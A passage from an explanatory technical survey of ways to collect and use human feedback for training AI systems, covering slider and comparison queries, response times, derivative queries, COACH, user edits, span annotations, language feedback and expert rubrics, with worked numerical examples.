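The researchers then ran two studies with 18 and 14 people, who answered ten questions of each kind. Slider answers were clearly better for predicting people's later slider answers. But people didn't rate the robot's final behaviour significantly higher when it had learned from sliders, and they found sliders harder to use than comparisons with an "about equal" option, and no more expressive. The answers were also much noisier than in the main simulations. The researchers assumed a standard deviation of 0.35 for real people, on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with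 0.1 for simulated ones. The task was simple, so a harder one might have shown more benefit.

### Asking which pair is easier

*Comparing Comparisons* describes a *distinguishability query*, which gives information about the strength of a preference without asking for a number. People see two pairs of outputs, pick the pair that is easier to tell apart, and judge only that pair. Suppose an overseer sees replies A and B alongside replies C and D, says that A and B are easier to tell apart, and prefers A. The developer learns that A is better than B, and that the gap between A and B is probably larger than the gap between C and D. With enough such answers, a developer can work out the relative sizes of the gaps. If the pairs came from different prompts, the answers could in principle supply the information missing from Ana's and Ben's comparisons.

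The peer-reviewed 2025 version of *Comparing Comparisons* reports faster learning from less data on standard tasks, especially classical control problems such as keeping a simulated mechanism balanced. The method also avoids wasting effort on pairs that are nearly impossible to judge, but the overseer must look at four outputs to give one preference.

For language models, an easy comparison may not be an important one. A typo is easy to spot, but noticing a wrong drug dose may take specialist knowledge. An overseer could truthfully say that the pair with the typo was easier to compare, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the typo mattered more. In such cases, the query has the same weakness as choice frequencies.

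### Timing the answer

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, so a developer can also estimate strength by timing them. Psychologists often describe this with the *drift-diffusion model*. A person gathers noisy evidence about two options until the balance reaches a threshold for one of them. If v is the difference in value and a is the threshold, the model gives:

Chance of choosing the better option = 1 / (1 + e^−2av)

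Average decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

The first formula is Bradley–Terry with a different scale. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so for strong preferences the decision time is roughly a/v. With a threshold of 1, the formulas give these values:

| Difference in value | Chance of choosing the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
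| 6 | 99.999% | 0.17 |

A developer would need thousands of answers to tell a difference of 3 from a difference of 6 by choices alone, but people decide in half the time when the difference is 6. For this reason, *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) found that response times help most when preferences are strong. In simulations based on three real datasets, adding response times to choices made it quicker to identify a person's favourite option.

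Response times can also help when people disagree. Suppose six of ten labellers prefer reply A by 1 unit each, and four prefer reply B by 3 units each. A wins the vote, but B is better on average by 0.6 units. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that choices and response times together can recover this average, even if the labellers are anonymous and each answers only once. Their main result assumes that everyone has the same threshold. Without that assumption, a cautious person with strong preferences can look like a hasty person with weak ones.

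The researchers tested the method on synthetic data and on choices between sums of money at different dates. It is harder to apply to chatbot replies, because labellers spend much of the time reading. A labeller may also need several minutes to check a dangerous claim but only a second to spot a typo, which would make the preference based on the typo look stronger.

### Strength labels in language-model training

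Kaufmann and colleagues tested several signals of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of chatbot replies and said whether their preference was slight or clear. Their method, ResponseRank, sorts comparisons by apparent strength and trains the reward model to give the stronger ones larger score gaps. When they used response times or stated strength, they sorted each person's answers separately, so that a slow reader's answers wouldn't all look like weak preferences.

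Agreement among the four people worked best, raising accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 by 3 percentage points over plain Bradley–Terry training. Stated strength added only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Response times did poorly, possibly because the time spent filling in reasons and other ratings obscured how long the labellers took to decide.

Agreement is how often people choose the same reply, so this result is encouraging for the Bradley–Terry approach, provided that the developer pays several people to judge each pair. It doesn't answer the objection about typos, because people agree about both typos and dangerous errors, and a benchmark that tests which reply is better doesn't test how much the difference matters.

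Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often make up an opinion when asked for one. In two datasets used for RLHF, they found that removing the most inconsistent annotators moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale and reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Labellers who are asked for prices may make those up too.

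## Can a person tell a system which way to change?

A price can record how much better one reply is than another, but not what the system should try next. A *derivative query* is a question about how quality would change if the system altered its output slightly in some direction. *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) gives the example of an optician who switches lenses and asks "better or worse?"

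Suppose two numbers describe a reply about why the sea is salty: x for how detailed it is and y for how technical. An overseer's opinion of the reply follows this formula:

f(x, y) = −(x − 3)² − 2(y − 1)²

The best reply is at (3, 1), where f is 0. The system currently writes replies at (1, 0), where f is −6. Neither the system nor the overseer has access to the formula, and the overseer can only judge replies.

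A *directional derivative* is the rate at which f changes as the reply moves in a given direction. At (1, 0), f rises at a rate of 4 per unit of extra detail and 4 per unit of extra technicality. These rates form the *gradient*, written ∇f = (4, 4). For any direction u of length 1, the directional derivative is ∇f · u, the sum of each rate times the matching part of u. Adding detail and technicality equally gives 4/√2 + 4/√2, or about 5.7, which is the steepest possible rise. Adding detail while removing technicality at the same rate gives 0. A system given the gradient could therefore find the small change that helps most.

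### Comparing a reply with a changed copy

Hardly anyone could look at a reply and report a rate of 4. But an overseer can compare the reply with a slightly more detailed copy, and if they prefer the copy, f probably rises in that direction. The answer gives the sign of the directional derivative and leaves out its size. If the overseer answers according to the Bradley–Terry model, the result depends heavily on how large the change is:

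| Detail added | Change in f | Chance that the overseer prefers the changed reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +0.04 | 51% |
| 0.1 | +0.39 | 60% |
| 1 | +3 | 95% |
| 5 | −5 | 0.7% |

With a step of 0.1, the developer needs about 110 answers before the share favouring the better reply is two standard errors above one half. With a step of 0.01, the developer needs about 10,000. A step of 5 gives a clear answer but the wrong direction, because it goes from x = 1 to x = 6, well past the best value of 3. The overseer is right that the new reply is worse, but a developer who took this as the sign of the derivative would make the replies less detailed.

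Comparing two changed copies, one on each side of the present reply, helps with both problems. The replies at x = 0.9 and x = 1.1 differ by 0.8 in f, so the overseer picks the better one 69% of the time and about 28 answers are enough. Equal steps on either side always give the right sign in this example because f is symmetric around its peak, but real preferences may be lopsided, and then the sign could be wrong.

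*Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue and Joachims, 2009) uses such comparisons to train search engines. Its method, *dueling bandit gradient descent*, picks a random direction, changes the search engine slightly in that direction, and uses people's clicks to judge whether they prefer the new version to the current one. If the new version wins, the system moves in that direction. Otherwise it stays put and tries another direction. Any single move can be a mistake, but helpful directions win more often, so on average the moves follow the gradient of a slightly blurred version of f.

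The method gets around part of the difficulty in the table by using one step size to try a change and another to move. The system can show the overseer a reply with 1 unit more detail, which they judge correctly 95% of the time, and then add only 0.1 units. Yue and Joachims tested combinations of the two sizes on real search data with simulated users, tuning a formula with 367 features. Ranking quality was best when moves were one hundredth the size of the trial step (0.595 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Moves ten times smaller or larger than that gave about 0.57.

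The search is slow when the system has many features. In d dimensions, a random direction of length 1 typically has only about 1/√d of its length along the gradient. With 10,000 dimensions, a random step of 1 therefore does about as much as a step of 0.01 along the gradient, and the overseer can only guess which version is better. Yue and Joachims prove that the average shortfall from the best version shrinks at least as fast as √d / T^(1/4) after T comparisons. With twice as many dimensions, the developer needs four times as many comparisons to keep the same guarantee. Halving the guaranteed shortfall takes sixteen times as many.

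This is a worst-case guarantee, and the method may do better in practice. But in simulations with 50 dimensions and 100,000 comparisons per run, the average shortfall over a run was still between 0.3 and 0.8 on five test problems, compared with about 1 for a random version. A developer who pays overseers to read explanations can't collect that many answers, though a search engine with millions of users can do so without asking them any questions.

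### Ranking several copies at once

*Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback* (Tang, Rybin and Chang, 2023) gets more information from each round by having people rank several randomly changed copies. If someone picks out the best three of five copies in order, the ranking gives nine comparisons, because the first copy beats four others, the second beats three and the third beats two. The system subtracts the worse copy from the better one in each comparison, averages the differences to estimate a good direction, and moves that way.

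The nine comparisons give less information than nine separate ones because they share copies. If one copy has an odd change, it affects every comparison that includes that copy. Tang and colleagues show that when the person names only the best copy, adding more copies reduces the noise only up to a point. To reduce it further, the person has to rank more of the copies.

They also use a question to decide how far to move. The system shows the current version alongside several versions at different distances in the estimated direction, and the person picks the best. If the person picks the current version, the step hasn't helped.

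Tang and colleagues prove that the smallest gradient, or slope, that the system has met after T rounds shrinks in proportion to √(d/T), where d is the number of dimensions, so twice as many dimensions need twice as many rounds. Unlike Yue and Joachims's proof, theirs works for functions with several peaks, but a gradient of zero doesn't mean that the system has found the highest peak. The proof also assumes that people never make a mistake in ranking. Tang and colleagues recognize that this assumption conflicts with their method, which in theory works best with tiny changes. Their practical rule is to make the changes as small as possible while people can still tell the copies apart. They applied the method to Stable Diffusion, an image generator, by changing the numbers from which it produces a picture, and report much more detailed images after a few rounds of ranking.

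### How many comparisons any method needs

Jamieson and colleagues asked how well any method could do if it learned only from comparisons. They assumed that f has a single peak and curves down from it in every direction, as in the example. The answer depends on how reliable people remain as the differences between options shrink.

If people pick the better option 75% of the time, however close the two are, the number of comparisons must grow at least in proportion to the number of dimensions, but each halving of the error adds only a fixed number of comparisons per dimension. Under Bradley–Terry, reliability falls towards 50% as the options get closer. The error then can't shrink faster than √(n/T), where n is the number of dimensions and T the number of comparisons. Halving the error therefore takes at least four times as many comparisons, and doubling the dimensions takes at least twice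 as many to reach the same error. The method that Jamieson and colleagues propose may need eight times as many when the dimensions double, so the best achievable increase is between twofold and eightfold.

They found the same limit for noisy ratings, so developers lose little in this respect by using comparisons. With noisy reports of the gradient itself, the error can shrink in proportion to 1/T, so making it ten times smaller takes ten times as many answers instead of a hundred times as many. That is a good reason to look for questions that ask about the direction of change more directly than "which of these two is better?"

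### Stopping at the best point on a line

With a line query, the developer could fix technicality at 0 and give the overseer a slider for detail. The overseer would stop at x = 3, where the derivative along the line is zero. This would show how much detail to add, while a comparison near x = 1 would have shown only that more detail helps.

The reply at (3, 0) still isn't the best one. Its gradient is (0, 4), so it should be more technical, and a slider for technicality would take it to the peak at (3, 1). Two answers are enough here because the best level of detail doesn't depend on how technical the reply is, or vice versa. If readers instead tolerated technical language better in a longer reply, adding 2(x − 3)(y − 1) to f, the overseer would stop the first slider at x = 2 and the next at y = 0.5. Each further pair of answers would halve the remaining distance to the peak.

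A slider can also change several settings at once. In *Computational Design with Crowds*, Koyama and Igarashi (2018) describe *sequential line search*, in which each slider runs from the best version so far to another version that a statistical model identifies as promising. They used it with online workers to adjust six colour settings of a photograph. For each of 15 sliders, the system posted seven tasks at $0.05 each and took the median position once at least five workers had answered. Each finished photograph cost $5.25, and those in one set of examples took an average of 68 minutes each.

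Other workers preferred these photographs to the originals and to the automatic corrections of Photoshop and Lightroom. Three runs on one photograph, each from a different starting point, moved towards similar colours within four or five rounds. Taking the median reduces the effect of careless workers, but it is only suitable when people broadly agree. If some workers like warm colours and others like cool ones, the result depends on which group happens to answer.

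*Sequential Gallery for Interactive Visual Design Optimization* replaces the line with a plane. The user sees a grid of 25 versions, clicks the best, and gets a finer grid around it, with four clicks in each round. In simulations with 5 to 20 settings, this method needed fewer rounds than sequential line search. Six people then used it to adjust 12 colour settings on two photographs each. They said they were satisfied in 11 of the 12 tasks, after an average of 5.4 rounds of about 15 seconds, or roughly 80 seconds in all. No one used ordinary sliders for comparison, so the study doesn't show whether the grid was faster. The one participant who claimed expertise in photo editing asked for direct control of the settings in addition to the grid.

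### Is one slider answer worth infinitely many comparisons?

*Projective Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Mikkola, Todorović and colleagues, 2020) claims that a line query is equivalent to infinitely many comparisons. In one sense this is true, because if x = 3 is the best point on the line, it beats 2, 4, 3.1 and every other point.

Most of those comparisons add nothing, though. If quality rises to a single peak and then falls, knowing that 3 beats 2.9 and 3.1 is enough, because the peak must then lie between 2.9 and 3.1. On a slider with 100 positions, seven accurate comparisons of well-chosen neighbouring positions could find the best one, because seven yes-or-no answers can distinguish 128 possibilities. Real people would need more comparisons, since neighbouring positions are hard to tell apart, but they don't place sliders perfectly either. If an overseer can only get within ten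 positions of their favourite, their answer narrows the choice to about a fifth of the slider, which two or three accurate comparisons could also do.

The paper's mathematics gives a slider answer less weight than the claim suggests. It treats the errors in the infinitely many comparisons as independent, although all involve the same chosen point and the same moment of judgement. It then gives each comparison an infinitely small weight. As a result, on a line of length 1, a single slider answer can favour one theory of what the person wants over another by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7, whereas a single comparison can favour one by a factor of 19 if one theory gives the answer a 95% chance and the other gives it 5%. An earlier version of sequential line search recorded each slider answer as two comparisons, between the chosen point and each end of the slider. Mikkola and colleagues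 note that its developers tried adding more points and saw no significant improvement.

Line queries still did much better than comparisons in the simulations. With 100 questions and between 2 and 20 dimensions, even randomly chosen lines beat comparisons selected by an algorithm. On the two-dimensional problem, random line queries almost immediately matched the result of 2,000 random comparisons. However, the simulated person in these tests found the best point on each line almost exactly.

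In a small test with people, three participants helped place a camphor molecule on a copper surface by setting the six numbers for its position and rotation one at a time. They answered 24 queries per run, and a physics simulation then found the nearest stable arrangement and its energy, where lower is better. The two experts reached about −1.0 electronvolts in all four runs. The non-expert reached about −0.77 in both runs, while a program that answered at random ranged from −0.64 to −0.96. Both experts already knew the right arrangement, so the experiment shows that sliders can record what an expert knows. It does not show whether sliders would help someone discover an answer, or do so better than comparisons.

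Participants had trouble judging the molecule's height above the surface by eye. Mikkola and colleagues expect a slider to become harder to use the more settings it changes at once, and they used only single-setting sliders with people. Yet in their 20-dimensional simulation, sliders that could change several settings together worked best. The sliders most useful to the algorithm may therefore make little sense to the person using them. As with a forced comparison, the system may also record a favourite for someone who has no preference.

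### Saying "more" or "less"

An overseer can also answer a derivative query without seeing a second version. When asked whether the reply about the sea should be more detailed, the overseer at (1, 0) says "more", which gives the sign of the derivative. The developer doesn't have to choose a size for the change, but the overseer has to imagine what the change would do.

*Sign Primal-Dual Gradient Dynamics for Supply-Demand Coordination under Binary Human Feedback* (Miyaoka, Urata and Inoue, 2026) uses such answers to divide a limited resource among buyers. A buyer may not be able to put a number on what an extra unit is worth to them, but can say whether they want more or less at the current price. The system raises or lowers each buyer's share at a constant rate according to the answer. The supplier raises the price when total demand exceeds supply and lowers it when demand falls short.

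In the simulation, four buyers shared seven units of computing capacity, but ideally they wanted 11.5 in total. At the best division, the price was about 0.84 and the shares ranged from about 1.3 to 2.4 units. The system reached this division without learning how strongly any buyer felt. This worked because the buyers responded differently to the price, and those who cared more about a shortfall kept saying "more" for longer.

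Miyaoka and colleagues prove that the shares reach the best division if they adjust faster than the price moves them. When the researchers slowed the adjustment tenfold, two of the four buyers no longer met this condition. The proof also assumes that buyers answer continuously. The simulation approximated this by collecting an answer from every buyer a thousand times per simulated second, and each had answered about 120 times before all four were keeping up with the price. No people took part, and it's hard to imagine anyone answering that often.

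With fewer answers, each one has to move the share further, and the system starts to overshoot. The same would happen with the reply about the sea. If every "more" adds 0.3 units of detail, the reply climbs from x = 1 to 2.8 in six steps, and the next step takes it past 3 to 3.1. The overseer says "less", and the reply goes back to 2.8 and keeps jumping between the two. Smaller steps near the end would bring it closer to 3, but the overseer would also find it harder to tell whether they wanted more or less detail.

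### Drawing an arrow

In *An Interactive Human-Machine Learning Interface for Collecting and Learning from Complex Annotations* (Erskine, Clifford and colleagues, 2024), annotators teach a program to separate two groups of points on a screen. An annotator who sees a point in the first group can draw an arrow towards the second to show that the point would eventually change groups if it moved in that direction.

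The program should then become less confident that the point belongs to the first group as the point moves along the arrow. In symbols, if p is the program's probability for the first group and d is the arrow, ∇p · d should be negative. The researchers add a training penalty that is close to 0 when the sign is right and close to 2 when it is wrong. A developer could adapt this to a reward model by requiring the predicted reward to rise along the direction an overseer has drawn.

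An arrow gives information about the space around a point, which a label doesn't, so it might help most when there are few examples. Erskine and colleagues demonstrated the tool with only nine examples, but they drew the arrows in two dimensions, on groups that anyone could separate by looking. The demonstration therefore checks that the penalty works but provides little evidence about whether people can give useful directions in harder cases.

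### Treating approval as a direction

A language model has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and no person could say which of them to raise. With an algorithm called COACH, the person only has to approve or disapprove of what the system just did. The algorithm works out which change in the parameters would make that action more likely, then moves them in that direction if the person approved and in the opposite direction if the person disapproved.

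*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) models a person's feedback on an action as the action's *advantage*, which is how much better it is than the policy's usual behaviour in the same situation. Suppose a short reply is worth 2 and a detailed one is worth 6. A policy that writes detailed replies 10% of the time averages 2.4, so a detailed reply has an advantage of 3.6. Once the policy writes them 90% of the time, the average is 5.6 and the advantage falls to 0.4. A person whose feedback follows the advantage will therefore praise detailed replies warmly at first and hardly at all once they are common.

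COACH changes the parameters θ by this amount:

Δθ = α × feedback × ∇π / π

Here α sets the size of the step, π is the probability that the policy gave to the action, and ∇π is the direction of parameter change that raises that probability most steeply. Dividing by π corrects for common actions getting feedback more often. If the feedback equals the advantage, these changes on average follow the gradient of the policy's expected reward. RLHF for language models commonly uses a similar update, with an advantage that the algorithm calculates from reward-model scores.

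MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people's feedback depends on the policy by having online workers train a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing certain squares. Workers first watched the dog make two attempts, which were bad, all right or good depending on their group. On the third attempt, every group saw the same all-right route, which avoided the forbidden squares but wasn't the shortest. Workers scored each step from −50 to 50.

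The first step of that third attempt got an average of +9.8 from people whose dog had been bad, −18.3 from those whose dog had been all right, and −10.8 from those whose dog had been good. People praised or punished the same action depending on what the dog had done before. A system that treats feedback as a fixed score for each action could unlearn a good action because people praised it less over time.

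The experiment is weaker evidence that feedback equals the advantage. A dog that had been all right and stayed all right was doing as well as usual, so its advantage was zero, but people scored it well below zero. The dog that got worse should have had the lowest score but didn't, although the difference between those two groups wasn't statistically significant. People seem to have judged the dog partly against its past behaviour and partly against what they wanted it to do.

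COACH's policy is guaranteed to reach a local optimum if the trainer's feedback matches the advantage, which is how much better or worse an action is than the policy's usual behaviour. The trainer can only estimate that usual behaviour by watching it. Feedback also arrives late. People take about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, and the robot on which MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so each piece of feedback arrived some 6 to 24 decisions after its target. The algorithm compensates by spreading feedback over several earlier decisions, and the researchers taught the robot five behaviours with it.

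### What would a direction be for text?

A photograph has a brightness setting, but there is no ready-made scale for how technical an explanation is. Text also changes in discrete steps. There is no sentence halfway between "the salt stays behind" and "the salt doesn't stay behind", and a change of one word reverses the meaning. A derivative query about text is therefore always about a specific edit, and the developer has to decide which edits count as small.

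Developers could ask about qualities that people already have names for, such as length or formality. An overseer can easily say that a reply should be shorter, but it is hard to produce a version that differs only in length. A language model that shortens the reply about the sea might also drop the part about evaporation, and the overseer's verdict would then cover both changes. A developer who only wants to know whether people prefer shorter replies in general may not need to ask, since a reward model can learn that from ordinary comparisons.

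Language models also represent text internally as long lists of numbers, and a developer could change those numbers slightly, as Tang and colleagues did with images. But a single number usually means nothing to a person, and changing it slightly might leave the reply the same or produce a quite different sentence. *Sequential Gallery* raises similar concerns about systems that generate three-dimensional shapes from 128 such numbers. Its method relies on a statistical technique that tends to do poorly with more than about 20 numbers to adjust.

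People can indicate direction more naturally by editing examples. For an earlier dataset, annotators had changed film reviews from positive to negative, or the reverse, while altering as little as possible. Erskine and colleagues treated the difference between the numerical versions of the original and edited reviews as an arrow, and used it with the same penalty as the arrows on the screen. They report that this can be done, but give no accuracy figures.

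Even with a good set of directions, making only small changes can leave the system stuck on a reply that is not the best. Suppose it explains why the sea is salty by comparing the sea to a kettle that boils dry. The overseer might prefer this reply to every slightly altered copy, and so answer every derivative query with "stop." A reply that starts with rivers might still be much better, but the overseer would only find out by seeing both. Developers who ask about directions therefore still need some comparisons between very different replies.

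## What do corrections and written criticism add?

Overseers who can edit a reply or comment on it choose which direction to give feedback on, whereas with a derivative query the developer chooses. So they may raise a problem the developer hadn't thought of.

Suppose a system answers the question about the sea like this: "Rivers carry minerals from rock into the sea. When the water evaporates, the salt rises with it and falls as rain." The first sentence is right and the second is wrong. An overseer compares this with a reply that is accurate, but also shorter and friendlier, and prefers the other reply. The developer can't tell from this whether the overseer objected to the error, the length or the tone. Other kinds of answer reveal more:

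| Kind of answer | What the overseer gives | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | "The other reply is better." | This reply is worse in some way |
| Marked span | Highlights "the salt rises with it and falls as rain" | Where the fault is |
| Reason | Ticks "inaccurate" on a list | What kind of fault it is |
| Edit | Changes the ending to "the salt stays behind" | One version without the fault |
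| Written criticism | "Water evaporates but salt doesn't, so this gets it backwards." | Where the reply went wrong and why |
| Written criterion | "The reply should say that salt stays behind." | A standard for judging other replies too |

An edit gives the developer a better reply but not the reason for the change. An overseer who rewrites a sentence may have thought it was wrong or just clumsy.

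### Edits as training data

People who use AI systems to write emails or code often correct the results anyway, so developers can collect edits without hiring anyone. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to train a language model on these edits. Each makes a different assumption about the effort behind an edit.

The simplest way to use an edit is to train the model to imitate the edited text. This assumes that the person fixed every problem. If a user corrects a claim about salt but leaves a clumsy opening, the model learns to write the clumsy opening too.

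The second way treats the edit as a comparison in which the person preferred the corrected version to the original. This only assumes that the edit made the reply better, so the person can stop editing before the reply is perfect. Direct preference optimization doesn't reward the model for an opening that both versions share, because the shared text cancels out.

The third way counts the changes and uses the total as a penalty, which the model learns to keep low. This assumes that worse replies need more editing. But a user can fix a dangerous error with a single change, such as inserting the word "not", and make dozens of changes to suit their taste in style. If a user misses an error or gives up on the reply, they make no changes, so the penalty is zero.

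Misra and colleagues argue that users have good reason to edit carefully because they need the result themselves. Their theory also assumes that if an ideal system would write reply B four times as often as reply A, people are four times as likely to change A into B as B into A. It further assumes that a person has at least some chance of turning any reply into the best one. This is plausible for an email in the user's own style, but less so for an explanation of a subject they don't know. They found that combining the three methods worked better than using any one alone, but they tested this on simulated users.

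### Marking the faulty words

Editing is harder work for a hired overseer, who has no use for the finished text. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), the language model did the rewriting instead. Annotators read two long replies, highlighted the parts they liked or disliked, ticked reasons on a list, and said which reply was better. The model then rewrote the disliked parts one at a time, and the researchers trained it to prefer each version to the one before.

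Annotators marked an average of 4.7 disliked parts per reply. The whole task took 455 seconds per pair of replies, compared with 419 seconds for a plain comparison. The difference was probably small because annotators spent most of their time reading the replies in both tasks.

Four people then judged replies from the trained models. The model trained on the rewrites got an Elo rating of 1634, and the one trained on plain comparisons got 1465. On the usual Elo scale, the first model would win about 73% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is wide, from 4 to 247 points. The number of training pairs doesn't explain the gap, because the rewrite method still scored 1620 when the researchers cut its 1,303 pairs down to match the others.

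It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the annotators. The researchers didn't try having the model find the faults in its own replies, so rewriting alone may account for some of the gain. The annotators also showed almost no agreement on exactly which words to mark, although they agreed moderately on which reply was better. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that annotators didn't have to mark every fault, so two people could mark different words and still accept each other's criticisms. Unmarked text therefore isn't necessarily good.

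### Asking for the reason

A *feature query* asks a person which feature mattered most in their choice between two options. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) added this question to comparisons between simulated car journeys. The features included speed, distance to other cars and position in the lane.

One study assumed that people explaining a choice between two options usually name the feature that contributes most to the difference in value. A feature's contribution is how much the options differ on it, multiplied by how much the person cares about it. Suppose one journey is faster by 3 units and the other keeps farther from traffic by 1 unit. If a passenger gives speed a weight of 1 and distance a weight of 5, speed contributes 3 and distance contributes 5, so the passenger should prefer the second journey and name distance. Without the named feature,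 the preference would also fit a passenger who dislikes speed.

Ten students answered 20 comparisons on their own and another 20 that each came with a feature query. The researchers learned a driving style from each set, then showed the students both styles in ten new situations. The students chose the style learned with feature queries 74% of the time. The two sets weren't quite equal, because the one with feature queries contained twice as many answers. Most of the students said the extra question was useful.

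The comparisons also became more reliable. In a pilot study, the estimated rationality coefficient was 1.6 for comparisons alone and 5.65 for comparisons with feature queries. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a person comparing two journeys that differ in value by 0.5 would choose the better one 69% of the time with the first coefficient and 94% of the time with the second. Thinking about reasons may have helped, but for comparisons with feature queries the algorithm also chose journeys that differed in fewer ways, which probably made them easier to compare.

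Feature queries need a list of features that people understand, which is easier to write for driving than for text. The overseer also can't give a reason that isn't on the developer's list.

### "Move more slowly"

People can instead give a direction in their own words. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) taught a robot arm from comments such as "move farther from the stove".

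The system first had to learn what the comments meant, using pairs of recorded movements, each with a sentence describing how the second differed from the first. It learned to represent movements and sentences as lists of numbers, so that adding the numbers for "move faster" to those for a movement gives the numbers for a faster movement. This stage involves no preferences, since "move faster" only describes how two movements differ.

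When a person later comments on a movement, the system adds the comment to the movement to get an imaginary improved version. It then uses the Bradley–Terry formula to train a reward model to score this version above the original. The system also learns from the person's choice of this comment over others. Someone who asks for more distance from the stove presumably cares less about speed at that moment, so the reward model learns to score the more distant version above a faster one.

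In the main test, ten people taught a robot to pick up a spoon without hitting a pan. Each gave 20 comments and 20 comparisons, in separate sessions, and after every five answers rated the movement that the system currently thought best. Half of them started with each method. The ratings were significantly higher overall with comments, and people took 11.3% less time per answer, even though they had to type, because they only had to watch one movement. Their opinions of the two methods were mixed:

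| People who found the method | Comments | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Time-efficient | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Adaptable | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Convenient | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The same ten people had used comments in an earlier study, so they may have been better practised at giving them. The robot had only 32 movements to choose from, and its training covered only speed, distance from the pan and success with the spoon. The system would struggle with a comment about an object it had never seen. It can do little to distinguish "slightly slower" from "much slower", because training pushes the numbers representing each comment towards the same overall size.

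### From criticism to a policy update

A comment about a long reply may praise one part and criticize another. If a developer turns it into a single score, the good parts share the blame for the bad ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TEXT2GRAD*, instead give separate rewards to *tokens*, the words and parts of words that a language model produces one at a time. The method has four steps:

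1. A critic reads a reply, writes a criticism, and quotes the good and bad phrases that it refers to.
2. The researchers train a reward model on these examples to write criticisms and pick out phrases itself.
3. The policy writes a new reply, and the reward model criticizes it. Each token in a good phrase gets +1, each token in a bad phrase gets −1, and the rest get 0.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm makes the rewarded tokens more likely and the penalized ones less likely.

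In the reply about the sea, "Rivers carry minerals from rock into the sea" might get +1 for each token and "the salt rises with it" might get −1. The update starts from this sum over the tokens:

Σ δₜ × ∇ log π(yₜ)

This is the COACH rule applied to each token yₜ, with the token's reward δₜ as the feedback, since ∇ log π equals ∇π / π. In practice, the researchers use *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which limits how far each update can change the policy. PPO also gives each token some credit or blame for later rewards, typically about 5% less for each token of distance. A penalty placed directly on a mistake therefore counts in full, while a penalty at the end of the reply, 20 tokens later, counts at about 36% of its strength.

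The main results compare Text2Grad with ordinary PPO, which gives each reply a single score. In one version of Text2Grad, the critic marked phrases without first explaining its reasoning.

| Test | PPO | Text2Grad, no explanation | Text2Grad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: similarity to human-written ones (ROUGE-L, from 0 to 1) | 0.262 | 0.275 | 0.291 |
| Code: programs that pass their tests, average of four benchmarks | 62.5% | 59.2% | 66.1% |
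| Open-ended questions: AlpacaEval 2.0 score | 32.4 | 28.6 | 34.7 |

Text2Grad relied heavily on written explanations. Without them, it did worse than training with single scores on code and open-ended questions, so marking phrases can be worse than giving a single score when the marks are poor.

But GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, wrote the criticism in the main experiments. Only one additional test, on summaries, used human feedback. Its ROUGE-L score was 0.286, close to the result with GPT-4o and better than PPO. This is encouraging, but there was no such test for code or open-ended questions. People also checked samples of the reward model's criticisms and judged between 82% and 94% of them correct, depending on the task.

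Much of a criticism's content also never reaches the policy. If the critic writes that the salt stays behind, the update makes the phrase "the salt rises with it" less likely but doesn't directly make the right explanation more likely. Omissions are even harder to handle, because there are no words to mark. In one of the paper's examples, the criticism is that a summary leaves out a writer's fear of rejection, but the phrases marked as bad are "first time author" and "finding a good editor".

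### Criteria written by experts

A criticism applies to one reply, but an expert can also write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for judging any reply to a question. For the question about the sea, a chemistry teacher might give 3 points for mentioning rivers, 5 points for saying that salt stays behind, and −5 points for saying that salt evaporates. The flawed reply would get 3 − 5 = −2 points.

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well AI systems answer health questions, uses rubrics of this kind. Each criterion is worth positive or negative points, and a grader decides whether the reply meets it (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). Some criteria concern factual accuracy, while others cover matters such as whether the reply sends the person to a doctor when it should.

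A criterion remains useful when the system changes, unlike a score for a single reply. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench's criteria to the summaries that Google's AI writes above search results, without having to ask doctors to read them. It graded 3,474 summaries against 41,180 criteria, a median of 12 per summary. About 70% of the criteria described something the summary should contain, and the rest something it should avoid.

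The language model GPT-4.1 did the grading. The researchers checked it on 3,000 older replies that doctors had already graded, using macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met". It scored 0.707, where 1 is perfect and coin-flipping would get about 0.5 if the two grades were equally common. The grades are informative but some way from interchangeable with a doctor's. Doctors may also disagree with each other, which would limit any grader's score.

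Narrow criteria seem to produce more consistent judgements than broad ones. *RubricsTree* (2026) split its criteria for health advice into yes-or-no questions, and its automated grader's agreement with six experts rose from 0.431 to 0.787, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The developers ran this test on their own system. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) also found that narrow criteria for specific cases gave more repeatable results than several broad ratings, and that ratings of how clearly someone explained information had poor reliability.

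This is a problem for rubrics, because developers turn to human judgement for qualities such as clear explanation. An expert can easily write a criterion about salt staying behind, but "explains it clearly" is as vague in a rubric as in a rating. If developers keep only the criteria that graders apply consistently, they may train a system to write replies that include every required fact but are hard to follow.

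### Can the system misread the words?

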